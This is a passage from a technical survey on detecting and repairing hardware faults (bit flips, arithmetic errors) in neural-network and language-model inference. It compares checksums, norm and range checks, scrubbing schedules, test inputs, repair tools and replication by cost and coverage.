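The tests used random errors of moderate size (a standard deviation of 2) instead of bit flips. Real flips in float32 weights tend to cause either tiny or enormous errors, and the software would have to remove any infinity or NaN before the solver could run. Solving the equations also takes far more computation than decoding an ordinary ECC. The researchers had to split the digit network's layer into groups to keep the problem manageable, and a single matrix in a language model can have tens of millions of weights. The method fits their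 intended use, a robot on Mars or near a radioactive source that can't easily fetch a clean copy of its weights.

### Recomputing only harmful errors in language models

Ordinary ABFT recomputes a multiplication whenever the checksums disagree. This wastes energy when a chip is deliberately run at low voltage, because small arithmetic errors are then frequent and mostly harmless. *ReaLM* uses the checksums to estimate whether the errors are likely to hurt the output, and recomputes only if they are.

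The circuit subtracts the expected column sums from the actual ones and adds up the differences. In the 2 × 2 example these are 8 and 16, with a total of 24. It then sets a size limit,

limit = b − (a − 1) × log₂(total difference),

and counts the columns whose difference exceeds it. If the count is above a second limit, the chip repeats the multiplication at normal voltage. The constants a and b and the limit on the count come from fault-injection experiments on the model, in which the researchers accepted a rise of 0.3 in perplexity or a loss of 0.5 per cent in accuracy.

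The rule needs both the size and number of errors because they affect the model differently. In the layers that compute an LLM's attention queries, keys and values, a few huge errors or many tiny ones did little damage, while a moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most. The attention output layer and the MLP's down-projection were much more fragile, and even a few large errors there badly degraded the result.

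The down-projection and the attention output layer are both fragile, and both feed directly into the running total, but only the down-projection outputs fewer numbers than it receives. This counts against the third section's idea that the down-projection is fragile because it narrows. Its position seems to matter more.

*ReaLM* simulated a 256 × 256 array of multipliers in a 14-nanometre process. The checking circuits increased area by 1.42 per cent and power by 1.79 per cent. For the attention keys of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 V without protection raised perplexity by 18.54. With *ReaLM* the rise was 0.29, and the chip used 23 per cent less energy than with earlier protection methods.

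The largest saving, 35.83 per cent, was for the attention values of the same model, while the fragile layers saved 2 to 3 per cent. Each figure is for one component at its own best voltage, between 0.65 and 0.83 V, so a chip that runs the whole model at one voltage would save less than the headline figure. The team also works on making errors rarer. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the order in which a chip adds up its products cut timing errors in image classifiers by a factor of 4.9, or 7.8 with a more elaborate ordering.

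*ReaLM* is a poor fit for flipped weights, which its design leaves to ECC. Repeating a multiplication fixes a temporary arithmetic error but not one caused by a bad weight in memory, so if the mismatch survives a repeat, the software should suspect the weights and reload them. One of *ReaLM*'s two hardware layouts computes eᵀW from the weights as they stream into the multipliers, so it misses every earlier memory error. The other keeps eᵀW in the array and could detect bad weights if software computed that row in advance. Ignoring small errors is also riskier with weights, because those errors last.

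### Norm bounds as a cheaper test

A much simpler check asks whether any output is impossibly large. Each output is the product of a row of weights w and a column of inputs x, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

|w · x| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x‖,

where ‖w‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The software multiplies the largest row norm in W by the largest column norm in X and raises an alarm if any output exceeds the result.

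In the 2 × 2 example both norms are √10, so no output can be larger than 10. The flip from 1 to 9 produces outputs of 18 and 21, which exceed that limit, so the norm test detects it. If a flip had instead turned the 2 in the first row into 3, the outputs in that row would have been 6 and 7. The norm test would miss this error because both outputs are below 10, but the column sums would be off by 1 and 2.

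In real layers, the gap between an ordinary output and the limit is much larger. The dot product of two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers is typically about 1/64 of the limit, so an ordinary output could grow about 60-fold before the check flags an error.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that this looseness hardly matters in ordinary language models. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights in bfloat16 on mathematics and reading questions. In each run they flipped one chosen bit position in 1, 2, 64 or 256 neighbouring outputs of one layer. On average across the models, the norm test kept 99 per cent of the V-ABFT checksums' detection ability. Neither method raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs. The gap is probably small because flips in the high exponent bits cause errors large enough for any test to detect, while most small errors fall within the checksums' own tolerance.

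The norm test was also faster. Comparing checksums slowed the models by about 6 to 13 per cent. Comparing norms slowed them by less than 5 per cent, and hardly at all for the two larger of the three models timed. At the largest batch size, 64 prompts, the two tests slowed the models by nearly the same amount. Working out the limits adds separate overhead, which the norm method reduced by 67 per cent on average.

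Checksums still did better in the router of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, where the norm test kept only 55 per cent of their detection ability. The router scores eight sub-networks and sends each token to the two with the highest scores, so a small error can change the choice without producing a large number. Adding up only eight outputs also produces less rounding error, so the checksum can use a tighter tolerance. The checksum takes little extra time because the router does little of the model's arithmetic.

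All these faults were in freshly computed outputs, so the 99 per cent does not carry over directly to stored weights. To detect faults in stored weights, the software has to compute the weight norms in advance. If it computes them from the damaged weights, a weight that has grown to 10^37 raises the limit along with the output, and the inequality guarantees that the test passes. Altenbernd and colleagues timed both versions, and the one with stored norms was also faster.

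Norm bounds would almost never detect a bit flip in int8 weights. A row of 4,096 weights with a typical size of 30 has a norm of about 1,900. One flip changes a weight by at most 128, which can move the output by no more than 7 per cent of the bound, and a normal output is only about 2 per cent of the bound. An integer checksum, which needs no tolerance, detects the same flip whenever the weight's input is not zero.

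Neither test protects the KV cache, where an error too small to trigger an alarm can persist. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned the cache off, making the model recompute its contents at each step, fewer undetected faults changed the text. They also could not check the multiplications inside the attention step, because a fast GPU routine merges them with other operations and leaves no intermediate result to check.

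## How often, and at which layers, should checks run?

How often to check depends on whether a later check can still find the error. A flipped weight stays in memory, so a check an hour later finds it just as well, and the only harm from the delay is some wrong answers in the meantime. But once a layer has finished, most checks on later layers will miss a wrong product from a faulty multiplier, because they treat that layer's output as valid input.

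*A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), a paper on large scientific calculations, calls detection latency the key problem with silent errors. Nothing marks the moment when the data go wrong, and the program notices only when its behaviour becomes odd. The usual remedy is to run a check at regular intervals. The gap between two checks is the detection interval, which engineers count in hours, inferences or layers:

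| Interval counted in | Typical check | Effect of a longer interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Reading all the weights through the memory's ECC (scrubbing) | Flips stay longer, and more codewords collect a second one |
| Inferences | Running a test input whose correct result is known | More wrong answers before the alarm |
| Layers, comparing the network's state | Comparing a layer's output with a correct copy | A later alarm |
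| Layers, using checksums | Comparing column sums before and after one multiplication | No protection for the layers in between |

The two layer intervals have different effects because the checks cover different amounts of computation. The output of block 16 depends on blocks 1 to 16, so comparing it with a correct copy tests all of them, and skipping the comparison at block 8 only delays detection. A checksum tests only one multiplication, so a checksum in block 16 would miss an error in block 9.

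An engineer can check stored weights one layer per inference, in rotation, using sums recorded while the weights were clean. In a network with 128 weight layers, this tests each layer once every 128 inferences and takes, on average, 1/128 of the work of checking every layer at each inference. Rotation does little against arithmetic errors, since 127 out of 128 would strike a layer that wasn't being checked at the time.

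### How often to scrub

Memory controllers scrub in two ways. When a program reads a damaged word, demand scrubbing writes the corrected word back to memory. Patrol scrubbing goes through all of memory in the background, so it also reaches words that no program has read for a long time. An ordinary language model reads nearly all its weights for every token, so a flipped bit usually reaches the ECC check within a fraction of a second. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, an idle sub-network can go unread for hours, and only patrol scrubbing will find a flip there during that time.

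Let λ be the probability that a given bit flips in an hour, and T the number of hours between scrubs. Each bit flips during one interval with probability λT. By the SECDED failure formula, a codeword of n bits then collects two flips with probability C(n,2) × (λT)². There are 1/T intervals in an hour, so double errors in one codeword arise at a rate of about

C(n,2) × (λT)² / T = C(n,2) × λ² × T per hour.

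Halving the scrubbing interval T halves the rate of uncorrectable errors but doubles the number of reads. The uncorrectable error rate is proportional to T and to the square of the bit-flip rate λ, so a memory with ten times as many flips needs scrubbing a hundred times as often to keep the same uncorrectable error rate.

The 8.5-billion-weight float16 model from the first section fills about 2.1 billion codewords of 72 bits. The table gives the expected time between double errors in the whole model, for the highest data-centre error rate in the second section and for the mobile-phone memory tested in Barcelona. The calculation counts every logged error as an independent flip.

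| Memory | Flips per bit per hour | Scrub monthly | Scrub daily | Scrub hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter supercomputer | 5 × 10^−13 | 120,000 years | 3.5 million years | 84 million years |
| Mobile-phone memory | 2.4 × 10^−8 | 27 minutes | 13 hours | 13 days |

For the phone memory, whether the machine is usable depends on the scrubbing interval. For the data-centre memory, even monthly scrubbing looks excessive, but the A100s on the Delta supercomputer averaged one uncorrectable memory error per GPU every 32 years, about 3,600 times the rate predicted for monthly scrubbing. Most of those errors came from weak cells that failed repeatedly, and others from faults that flip several bits at once, leaving no time for a scrub between flips.

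Scrubbing still gives an early warning in such a machine, because a corrected error that keeps returning at one address suggests a failing cell that should be taken out of use. It also takes little time: an A100 can read its memory at about 1.5 TB a second, so reading this model's 17 GB takes about 11 milliseconds, or 0.0003 per cent of an hour.

### How far apart along the layers

Suppose that a check takes c times as long as one layer, and that a fault strikes any given layer with probability q. The software keeps the last activations that passed a check, so that it can go back to them. With one check after every k layers, each layer bears 1/k of a check. A stretch of k layers contains a fault with probability of about qk, and the software then repeats all k layers, which adds qk² to the stretch and qk to each layer in it. The total is

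overhead per layer = c/k + qk.

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

k = √(c/q).

With c = 0.05 and q = 10^−6, the best spacing is about 224 layers. The language model Phi-3.5-mini has only 128 weight layers (32 blocks of four), so it is best to check once, at the end. This adds about 0.05 per cent to the running time, compared with 5 per cent for a check after every layer.

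The fault probability of ordinary hardware is far below even 10^−6. If a layer takes a tenth of a millisecond and a GPU makes an error every 3.5 years, which the second section found to be pessimistic, q is about 9 × 10^−13. The best spacing between checks is then about 235,000 layers, or more than 1,800 tokens of Phi's output. The formula also assumes that repeating the layers corrects the error, but this doesn't repair a flipped weight.

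The rule is a simple case of a problem from supercomputing, where saving a program's state can take as long as checking it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) looks for the pattern of checks and saves that wastes the least time, given how long it takes to check, save, recover and restart. The faster of the two operations, checking or saving, should happen more often. If saving is faster, the program saves several copies for each check and makes the last save right after the check, so that one copy is known to be good. An inference program rarely faces this choice, because the activations passing between two blocks are small and easy to keep.

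At natural error rates, then, saved recomputation can't justify frequent checks. A deadline can. A car's vision system has to deliver each frame on time, including the rare frame with a fault in it. For a network of L layers with one fault, the longest possible run takes about

L + cL/k + k

layer-times, and this is smallest at k = √(cL). The fault probability has dropped out of the formula. With 128 layers and c = 0.05, the best spacing is two or three layers, and the worst run takes about 133 layer-times. With one check at the end it would take 256.

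Masking is another reason to check often. Before the next check, an error can shrink below the tolerance or disappear in a pooling step. The output is usually fine when this happens, but if a flipped weight caused the error, the weight is still wrong and the error may not be masked on the next input. Checks close to the damaged layer are more likely to detect the error. Checksums can't be spaced several layers apart, because each one covers only its own layer.

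### Checksums on the fragile layers only

If skipped layers have no protection, it makes sense to skip those where errors do little harm. Huang and colleagues put checksums only on the attention output layer and the MLP's down-projection. Across four benchmarks and three language models, this removed between 80.0 and 90.3 per cent of the accuracy loss that faults caused, although the protected layers did only 31 to 32 per cent of the matrix-multiplication work.

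That share is the ratio of two amounts of checking, calculated from the number of arithmetic operations. The experiment did not measure the slowdown. If the saving carried over in full, the 6 to 13 per cent slowdown that Altenbernd and colleagues measured for checksums would fall to about 2 to 4 per cent.

The coverage figures may be too high because the fault injector appears to choose a part of the block first and then a location within it, so small parts receive as many faults as large ones. The widening layer, which goes unchecked, holds about 44 per cent of the weights in one of Phi's blocks. It would receive more faults if they were distributed in proportion to size, although it was also the most robust layer in the earlier tests.

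As defined, the check also misses flipped weights, because it computes the expected sums from the weights in memory. It sums over tokens, so when the model is writing an answer for a single user, there is only one token to sum over and the check repeats the whole multiplication. Using a stored sum of the weights avoids both problems.

Checksums don't cover the KV cache, where the fragile layers seem to follow no simple rule. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in Phi's cache, accuracy on a set of science questions was 82.5 per cent for flips in layer 8 and 73.3 per cent for flips in layer 9. The pattern changed with the model and the task.

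### Checks that depend on the input

The same fault can make a network misclassify one picture but not another, because some pictures are easier to classify than others. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this difference to decide which inputs need checking, as well as which layers. A small graph neural network, which works on nodes and the links between them, receives shrunken copies of the input and of each layer's weights. It labels each as vulnerable or not, and the program runs checksums only for those labelled vulnerable.

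To train this predictor, the researchers flipped bits in the input picture or in the results of a layer's arithmetic and recorded how much accuracy fell. They labelled anything with an above-average loss as vulnerable. Labelling took from 2 minutes to 6 hours, depending on the network. The predictor was right more than 95 per cent of the time on several of the five tasks.

The scheme needed 42 per cent fewer extra arithmetic operations than checksums on a fixed set of vulnerable layers, and 59 per cent fewer than checksums on every layer. The savings in running time were smaller, as the table shows in milliseconds per image with one injected fault.

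| Network | Inference alone | Added by checks everywhere | Added by predictor | Added by selected checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small photographs | 1.42 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| YOLOv3, object detector | 11.65 | 1.62 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B, vision transformer | 48.00 | 2.74 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The slowdown fell from 14 to 7.5 per cent for YOLOv3 and from 5.7 to 2.4 per cent for ViT-B. For AlexNet it fell only from 15 to 11 per cent, because the predictor takes up a larger share of a small network's running time. Xue and colleagues timed the scheme against checks everywhere but not against the fixed selection, so there is no time measurement corresponding to the 42 per cent figure.

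A batch with even one vulnerable picture needs the full check, so the researchers first sort the pictures into two queues. With 128 pictures in a batch, this reduced the added time from 0.067 to 0.051 milliseconds per picture, leaving little more to save.

All the injected faults were in inputs and arithmetic, not weights. If a bit flips in a weight, skipping the check on an easy image only delays detection until a harder one arrives, provided that the checksum uses stored sums and the predictor sometimes selects the damaged layer. Layers the predictor never selects stay unprotected.

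### Limits on the size of activations

A much simpler check compares each activation with the largest value seen in normal use. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested this on float32 image classifiers in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took the limits from about 143,000 clean training images and applied them after activation functions, pooling and steps that reshape or join data. The largest allowed value varied by layer from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16. None of the clean test images set off an alarm.

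When one random bit in the weights was flipped, an out-of-range value appeared in 98.9 to 99.7 per cent of the runs that ended in a wrong class. The share is so high because nearly all the harmful flips were in the top exponent bit. Errors also tend to grow as they pass through the network, so a range check at a later layer would probably detect most of those that an earlier check missed.

The spacing matters more for the repair, in which the program immediately replaces each out-of-range value and continues without a reload or a second run. The table gives the percentage of images that changed to a wrong class when flips hit only the sign and exponent bits of the weights.

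| Network | Flips | No limits | Value reduced to the limit | Value set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| | 10 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| | 10 | 65.0 | 53.5 | 0.5 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 10.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| | 10 | 62.4 | 54.9 | 1.2 |

Setting values above the limit to zero works much better than reducing them to the limit, because one bad weight in a convolution affects its filter's output across the whole image. If the program reduces all those outputs to the limit, the next layer receives an image in which one feature is present everywhere at full strength. If it sets them to zero, the feature is absent, and a classifier can usually still work without it. Reducing values to the limit worked nearly as well for flips in activations, which damage only single values.

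Values that have become infinity or NaN need a different response. Geissler and colleagues assume a backup system or a second run, but a second run helps only if the fault was in an activation. With ten flipped weights, about a fifth of the VGG-16 runs and a quarter of the AlexNet runs still ended in infinity or NaN despite the limits.

Like norm bounds, range limits suit floating-point networks and would miss most flips in int8 weights. Applying a limit takes one or a few simple operations per activation, but the study gives no timings because its software could apply some kinds of limit far more efficiently than others.

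### Running a test input at intervals

Running a known input through the network and comparing the output with a stored result tests the whole path from the first layer to the last, including weights, caches and arithmetic. If a test runs after every N real inputs and a flipped weight spoils every answer, the network returns an average of about N/2 wrong answers before a test detects the error.

This is a small number for a fleet of servers. At the lowest field rate, the million GPUs without ECC from the second section would have about 860 flips a month in top exponent bits. If each GPU answers 1,000 requests an hour, runs one test an hour, and gives only wrong answers between such a flip and the next test, the fleet would send out about 430,000 wrong answers a month, or one in every 1.7 million answers.

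What the test compares matters more than how often it runs. In CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, a random bit flip changes the predicted class for only about 5 per cent of pictures, so a test that compares only the class would need many pictures. Comparing all the class probabilities is far more sensitive. With this method, ten well-chosen pictures detect over 95 per cent of single bit flips in the weights, while ten random pictures detect fewer than 60 per cent. Engineers choose the pictures by flipping random bits in a clean copy of the network and keeping those whose probabilities change most often. Running the ten pictures after every 10,000 real ones adds 0.1 per cent to the computation.

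*LM-Fix* applies the same method to language models. It feeds the model a fixed text, lets it produce one token, and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference of less than a kilobyte. In its strictest mode it runs this test after each response, before the user receives it, but it can also run the test every few minutes. The table shows the percentage of single bit flips detected and, after the slash, the percentage slowdown for responses of up to 200 tokens. Each model received 500,000 flips, one at a time.

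| Model | Format | 1-token test | 40 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | float32 | 47.6 / 0.5 | 90.6 / 1.5 | 96.6 / 7.7 | 98.9 / 28.9 |
| Phi 4 mini | int8 | 34.8 / 0.5 | 99.6 / 0.7 | 99.8 / 1.4 | 99.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bfloat16 | 18.9 / 0.5 | 83.7 / 0.9 | 93.6 / 4.0 | 98.1 / 17.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | float16 | 24.3 / 0.4 | 81.0 / 0.6 | 91.1 / 1.0 | 97.7 / 3.5 |

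Longer texts detect more errors because each extra token multiplies the damaged weight by a different input, and an error is detected only if one of those products is large enough to survive rounding. The int8 model has the highest detection rate, probably because any int8 flip changes the weight by at least one full step. *LM-Fix* reports over 98 per cent detection with 200 tokens, but its results across ten models range from 91.1 to 99.8 per cent.

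The test passes only if the two sets of numbers are identical, so the hardware has to repeat a calculation exactly. Geissler and colleagues found that graphics cards produced infinity and NaN slightly differently at different batch sizes, so an operator should run the test with the same settings each time.

*LM-Fix* argues that longer intervals are also safe against attackers, because an early RowHammer attack on a GPU took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. Attacks in 2026 produced hundreds of times as many flips, which weakens that argument. A check that uses a fixed text also tests only the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model that the text activates, and an attacker who knows the text could look for flips that leave its result unchanged.

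### Looking only at the final output

A test input can't detect an error that affects only one real answer. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) instead check every real answer with a second, much smaller network whose only input is the classifier's final scores. A flipped weight disturbs the usual patterns in those scores. In one of their examples, a network for handwritten digits usually gives 6 its lowest score when the answer is 7. After a bit flip, the network misclassified a 5 as a 7, but gave 6 one of its highest scores.

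The researchers trained the small network on scores from runs with and without flipped bits. It adds about 1 per cent or less to the number of weights and leaves the classifier unchanged.

| Classifier | Wrong answers detected (%) | False alarms on correct answers (%) | Extra weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.3 | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 95.4 | 2.6 | 1.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 91.5 | 12.0 | 1.13 |
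| ShuffleNetV2 | 93.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 |
| MNASNet | 94.2 | 7.6 | 0.35 |

False alarms are the main difficulty. Half of the training and test examples were wrong answers, but such errors are extremely rare in use. If a fault caused a wrong answer on one picture in a million, the best of these detectors would raise about 27,000 false alarms for every real one. The researchers advise reloading the weights and repeating the inference after each alarm. ResNet-50's weights take up about 100 MB, so a disk that reads 5 GB a second can load them in 20 milliseconds. With false alarms on 3.8 per cent of the pictures, reloading would add about 0.8 milliseconds per picture on average. Comparing a checksum of the stored weights first would avoid most of the reloads.

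The true false-alarm rate could also be higher, because the training set contained only pictures that the undamaged classifier got right. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 19 per cent of its test pictures without any fault, and their scores may look as odd as those a fault produces.

Cano-Páez and colleagues also report that accuracy stays high at bit error rates that make the unprotected classifier fail. At a rate of 10^−6, ResNet-50 appears to score 18 points above its fault-free accuracy. The small network repairs nothing, so these figures probably measure how often it judges the classifier's answers correctly, not how often those answers are correct. By that measure, a detector that always raises the alarm scores 100 per cent when every answer is wrong.

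For language models, Huang and colleagues check the output at the first token, when it matters most. The model generates this token twice from the same KV cache, and if the two results differ, the software discards the work and starts again. The check detected 82.2 per cent of the arithmetic faults that lowered accuracy, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.4 per cent. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the cache, which both attempts use. Both also use the same stored weights, so the check will normally miss a flipped bit in a weight.

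Later tokens go unchecked, and some of them are important to the answer. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one answer to a maths problem. Faults at most of these steps didn't affect accuracy, but faults at two of them lowered it by up to 10 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model wrote numbers at those two steps that the rest of the calculation depended on. A fixed schedule probably couldn't pick out such steps in advance.

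### Repair after the alarm

The quickest response to an arithmetic error is to drop the suspect result. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) models hardware in which a chain of multiply-and-add circuits detects an error and discards its last four additions without repeating them. The check interval is then four additions, and recovery takes no time. To help a model tolerate the discarded additions, the researchers trained it while setting random groups of four inputs to zero, with a probability of up to 20 per cent per group. Recovery from a checksum alarm takes slightly longer because the software repeats one layer's multiplication, which takes about 1 per cent of a pass in a model with 128 weight layers.

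After an alarm, *LM-Fix* first clears the processor's caches and reruns the test, in case only the cached copy was bad. If the test still fails, the flipped weight needs a repair in memory, and the software compares each layer's output with a stored reference. This works only if every layer receives its correct input, because otherwise the outputs of all the layers after the damaged one would differ too. The positions of the wrong outputs show which columns of the weight matrix are damaged. The software then rotates the matrix by 90 degrees and repeats the test to find the damaged rows.

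Finally, it solves a system of linear equations for the weights where the suspect rows and columns cross. It treats the stored bits as whole numbers, which avoids rounding and restores the exact original values. After the repair, the software answers the user's prompt again. The method can repair up to 50 weights per layer and needs extra memory of 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model's size. Repair was over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

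That speed matters for a device that would have to fetch its model over a slow network. A server with a local disk will seldom need to reload its model when flips are this rare, and reloading takes only seconds. If the operator has stored a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer's weights, the server can reload only the damaged layer.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes software that locates damage with or without a clean copy of the model. When a clean copy is available, the software runs the same text through both models and compares their states block by block to find where they diverge. It then narrows the search to one part of that block and finally to individual weights. In one example, the states matched closely up to block 9, where the similarity dropped sharply. Replacing the damaged weights restored full accuracy in every test.

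Without a clean copy, the software looks for a damaged block by scaling each block's contribution to the running total slightly up or down and measuring how much the model's error on sample questions changes. The error barely changes if the block is healthy. If the block is damaged, the error rises sharply when its contribution is scaled up and falls when it is scaled down. The search takes two to eight passes per block, or 64 to 256 for a model with 32 blocks, and each pass covers at least 64 questions.

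The software then switches off the damaged block. Llama 3.2 3B scored 61 per cent on the MMLU exam before the bit flip, 3.2 per cent after it and 51 per cent with the block off. For Llama 3.1 8B the scores were 69, 3.9 and 56 per cent. Karamat and colleagues chose flips that do exceptional damage and tested single flips in only four blocks of each model, so a subtler error might be harder to detect. Where a clean copy exists, restoring it is better than losing 10 to 13 points, but a device without one can keep working until someone sends it a copy.

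## What does protection cost compared with full replication?

A device that stores spare copies of its network doesn't have to wait for someone to send a clean one, but the copies take much more memory and running time than ECC. For a 22.7 MB network, two extra copies take 45.4 MB, and running all three takes about three times as long as running one. Ordinary ECC takes 2.8 MB of extra memory and slows the network by up to about 10 per cent.

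When the two results of a duplicated step differ, the program can't determine which one is wrong, so it has to repeat the work or stop. With triplication, it can continue without a pause, because a voter passes on the value that at least two of the three results share.

### Copying the weights and repeating the computation

A program can replicate the stored weights, the computation or both. Suppose that a flip turns the int8 weight 3 into 67 and the layer multiplies it by 2. If the program multiplies twice from the same memory, it gets 134 both times and finds no error. A third run would also give 134, so majority voting wouldn't help. If the program stores two copies of the weight, it reads 67 and 3 and detects the mismatch before multiplying. But comparing the copies can't detect a faulty multiplier that returns 22 instead of 6 for 3 × 2.

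| Replicated | Flipped weight | Arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Computation twice, weights once | missed | detected |
| Weights twice, computation once | detected | missed |
| Both twice | detected | detected |
| Weights three times, computation once | corrected | missed |
| Both three times | corrected | corrected |

When a program duplicates both the weights and the computation, a mismatch that persists when the program reruns the layer points to a flipped weight. A stored checksum for each copy of the weights identifies the damaged copy, and the program overwrites it with the other. Two copies with checksums can therefore repair one damaged copy, as three copies can.

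Voting on the outputs masks a flipped weight but doesn't correct it in memory. If a flip in a second copy later affects the same output, the three copies may produce three different values, leaving no majority.

### The memory sum

The 22.7 MB network is the small vision transformer from the section on error-correcting codes, and it has 181,740,800 weight bits. The table gives the expected number of weight bits that are still wrong after correction, assuming independent flips. The vote compares the three copies bit by bit, so it fails only when at least two copies have a flip in the same place. At a bit error rate (BER) of p, the probability of this is about 3p² per bit.

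| Stored | Memory added (MB) | Wrong bits at 10^−5 | Wrong bits at 10^−4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Weights and SECDED | 2.8 | 1.3 | 130 |
| Two copies | 22.7 | detection only | detection only |
| Three copies and a vote | 45.4 | 0.05 | 5 |

Triplication leaves about 1/24 as many wrong bits as SECDED but uses 16 times the extra memory. Its advantage is larger for clustered faults, because a fault that scrambles a whole row of memory cells defeats SECDED but damages only one of the three copies if they are stored in different places.

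Full replication is harder to justify for large language models. The 8.5-billion-weight float16 model from earlier sections takes 17 GB, so three copies need 51 GB, more than the 40 GB of the smaller A100. Comparing copies on every pass would also at least double the data read from memory, which often limits how fast a model generates text. Since the program never changes the weights, it could instead compare two copies once an hour, which takes about 23 milliseconds on an A100.

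### Time and energy

In *FT-DeepNets* (2022), Baek, Chen and colleagues timed weight copying and repeated computation separately. They duplicated half the filters in the main part of SSD-VGG, an object detector. Storing the second set of weights and averaging it with the first took 29.6 MB and raised the time per image from 31.4 to 32.0 milliseconds. Also running the convolutions for both sets took 78 MB and 60.4 milliseconds per image. Repeating half the filters nearly doubled the time, probably because the extra convolutions and the averaging ran as separate steps that used the GPU poorly.

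Averaging the two copies suits only the simulated errors, in which values became stuck at zero. If a flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, averaging it with the good copy still gives about 16,384. Taking the smaller value would be safer.

*Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) measured full duplication on a desktop GPU and found that it doubled memory use and raised running time by up to 83 per cent. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) estimated from operation counts that triplication adds 200 per cent to running time.

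*Structural Coding*, which describes a software code against large memory faults, reported 4.38 per cent more energy use. The other studies did not measure energy, so for them the next table assumes that an inference takes 10 milliseconds on a chip drawing a constant 100 watts.

| Protection | Time (ms) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| *Structural Coding* | 10.3 | 1.04 |
| ECC at its slowest | 11.0 | 1.10 |
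| Full duplication | 18.3 | 1.83 |
| Full triplication, estimated | 30.0 | 3.00 |

The constant-power assumption probably underestimates duplication's energy use, because the extra multiplications can run on parts of the GPU that would otherwise sit idle, which saves time but still draws power.

### Duplicating only the vulnerable parts

In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* (2021), Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues duplicated only the most vulnerable feature maps, the outputs of individual filters. They ranked each feature map by its share of the network's multiplications times the chance that an error in it changes the predicted class. On seven int8 image classifiers, preventing 90 per cent of the harmful errors this way took 62 per cent more multiplications on average.

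Repeating whole inferences was more efficient. After classifying each picture, the program compares the probabilities of the two most likely classes and runs the network again if they are close, because a small error could then swap their order. In ResNet50, an error changed the answer for up to 18 per cent of pictures with a gap below 0.01, compared with an average of under 1 per cent over all pictures and networks. Preventing 90 per cent of harmful errors took 17 per cent more computation.

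Either method alone needed almost a full second run to prevent nearly all of them. Together they prevented 99.78 per cent for about 48 per cent more multiplications. On a Jetson Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, the duplicated feature maps slowed the GPU by 1.6 per cent and the CPU by 7.7 per cent, but these timings leave out the repeated inferences. The repeats can also cluster, so a series of confusing images, such as those of a foggy road, could double the work when a car has little time to spare.

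Mahmoud and colleagues injected errors only into activations because they assumed that ECC protects the weights. Duplicated filters have their own weights, so they would expose a flip in either copy. Repeated inferences would miss a flipped weight because both runs use the same weights. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest using a smaller, pruned network for the second run, which would also solve this problem because its weights are separate.

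Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped bits in the weights. Their program duplicates the most vulnerable channels and records the normal range of every channel's outputs. If only one copy gives a value outside the range, the program uses the other copy's value. If both values are in range but differ, it uses the smaller, and if both are out of range, it uses zero. With every channel duplicated and a bit error rate of 10^−4, AlexNet kept about as much accuracy as with triplication, while adding half as much memory.

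Range checks on all channels provided most of the protection. Without duplication, they kept the accuracy loss below 4 per cent at the highest error rates considered and slowed the networks by up to 11.4 per cent. Duplicating 15 per cent of the channels then reduced the remaining loss by 17 to 38 per cent, or at most about 1.5 percentage points, and added another 6.7 to 12 per cent to the running time.

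The researchers also pruned the least vulnerable channels before adding protection. The protected AlexNet ran 6 per cent faster than the unprotected original, but pruning alone would have made it 11 per cent faster. Protection itself added about 6 per cent to the running time and about 15 per cent to memory use.

### Choosing a check for each layer

Repeating a computation takes little extra time if the multipliers would otherwise be waiting for data. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) uses this to choose a check for each layer. A layer's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. NVIDIA's T4 GPU can perform 65 trillion 16-bit operations and move 320 billion bytes per second, a ratio of 203. A layer with an intensity below 203 leaves some of the multipliers idle.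 The layers of ResNet-50 have intensities from 1 to 511.

Kosaian and Rashmi first tried to fill the idle time with duplication. Keeping a second set of results used so many registers that fewer groups of threads could run at once. A version that added the repeated results into a few shared registers was faster, but still slowed the largest matrix multiplications by more than 70 per cent. They rejected duplication and chose between two kinds of checksum:

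- A checksum over the whole layer adds little arithmetic but needs extra memory traffic, so it suits layers that keep the multipliers busy.
- A checksum inside each GPU thread repeats more arithmetic but uses data that the thread has already loaded, so it suits layers that wait for memory.

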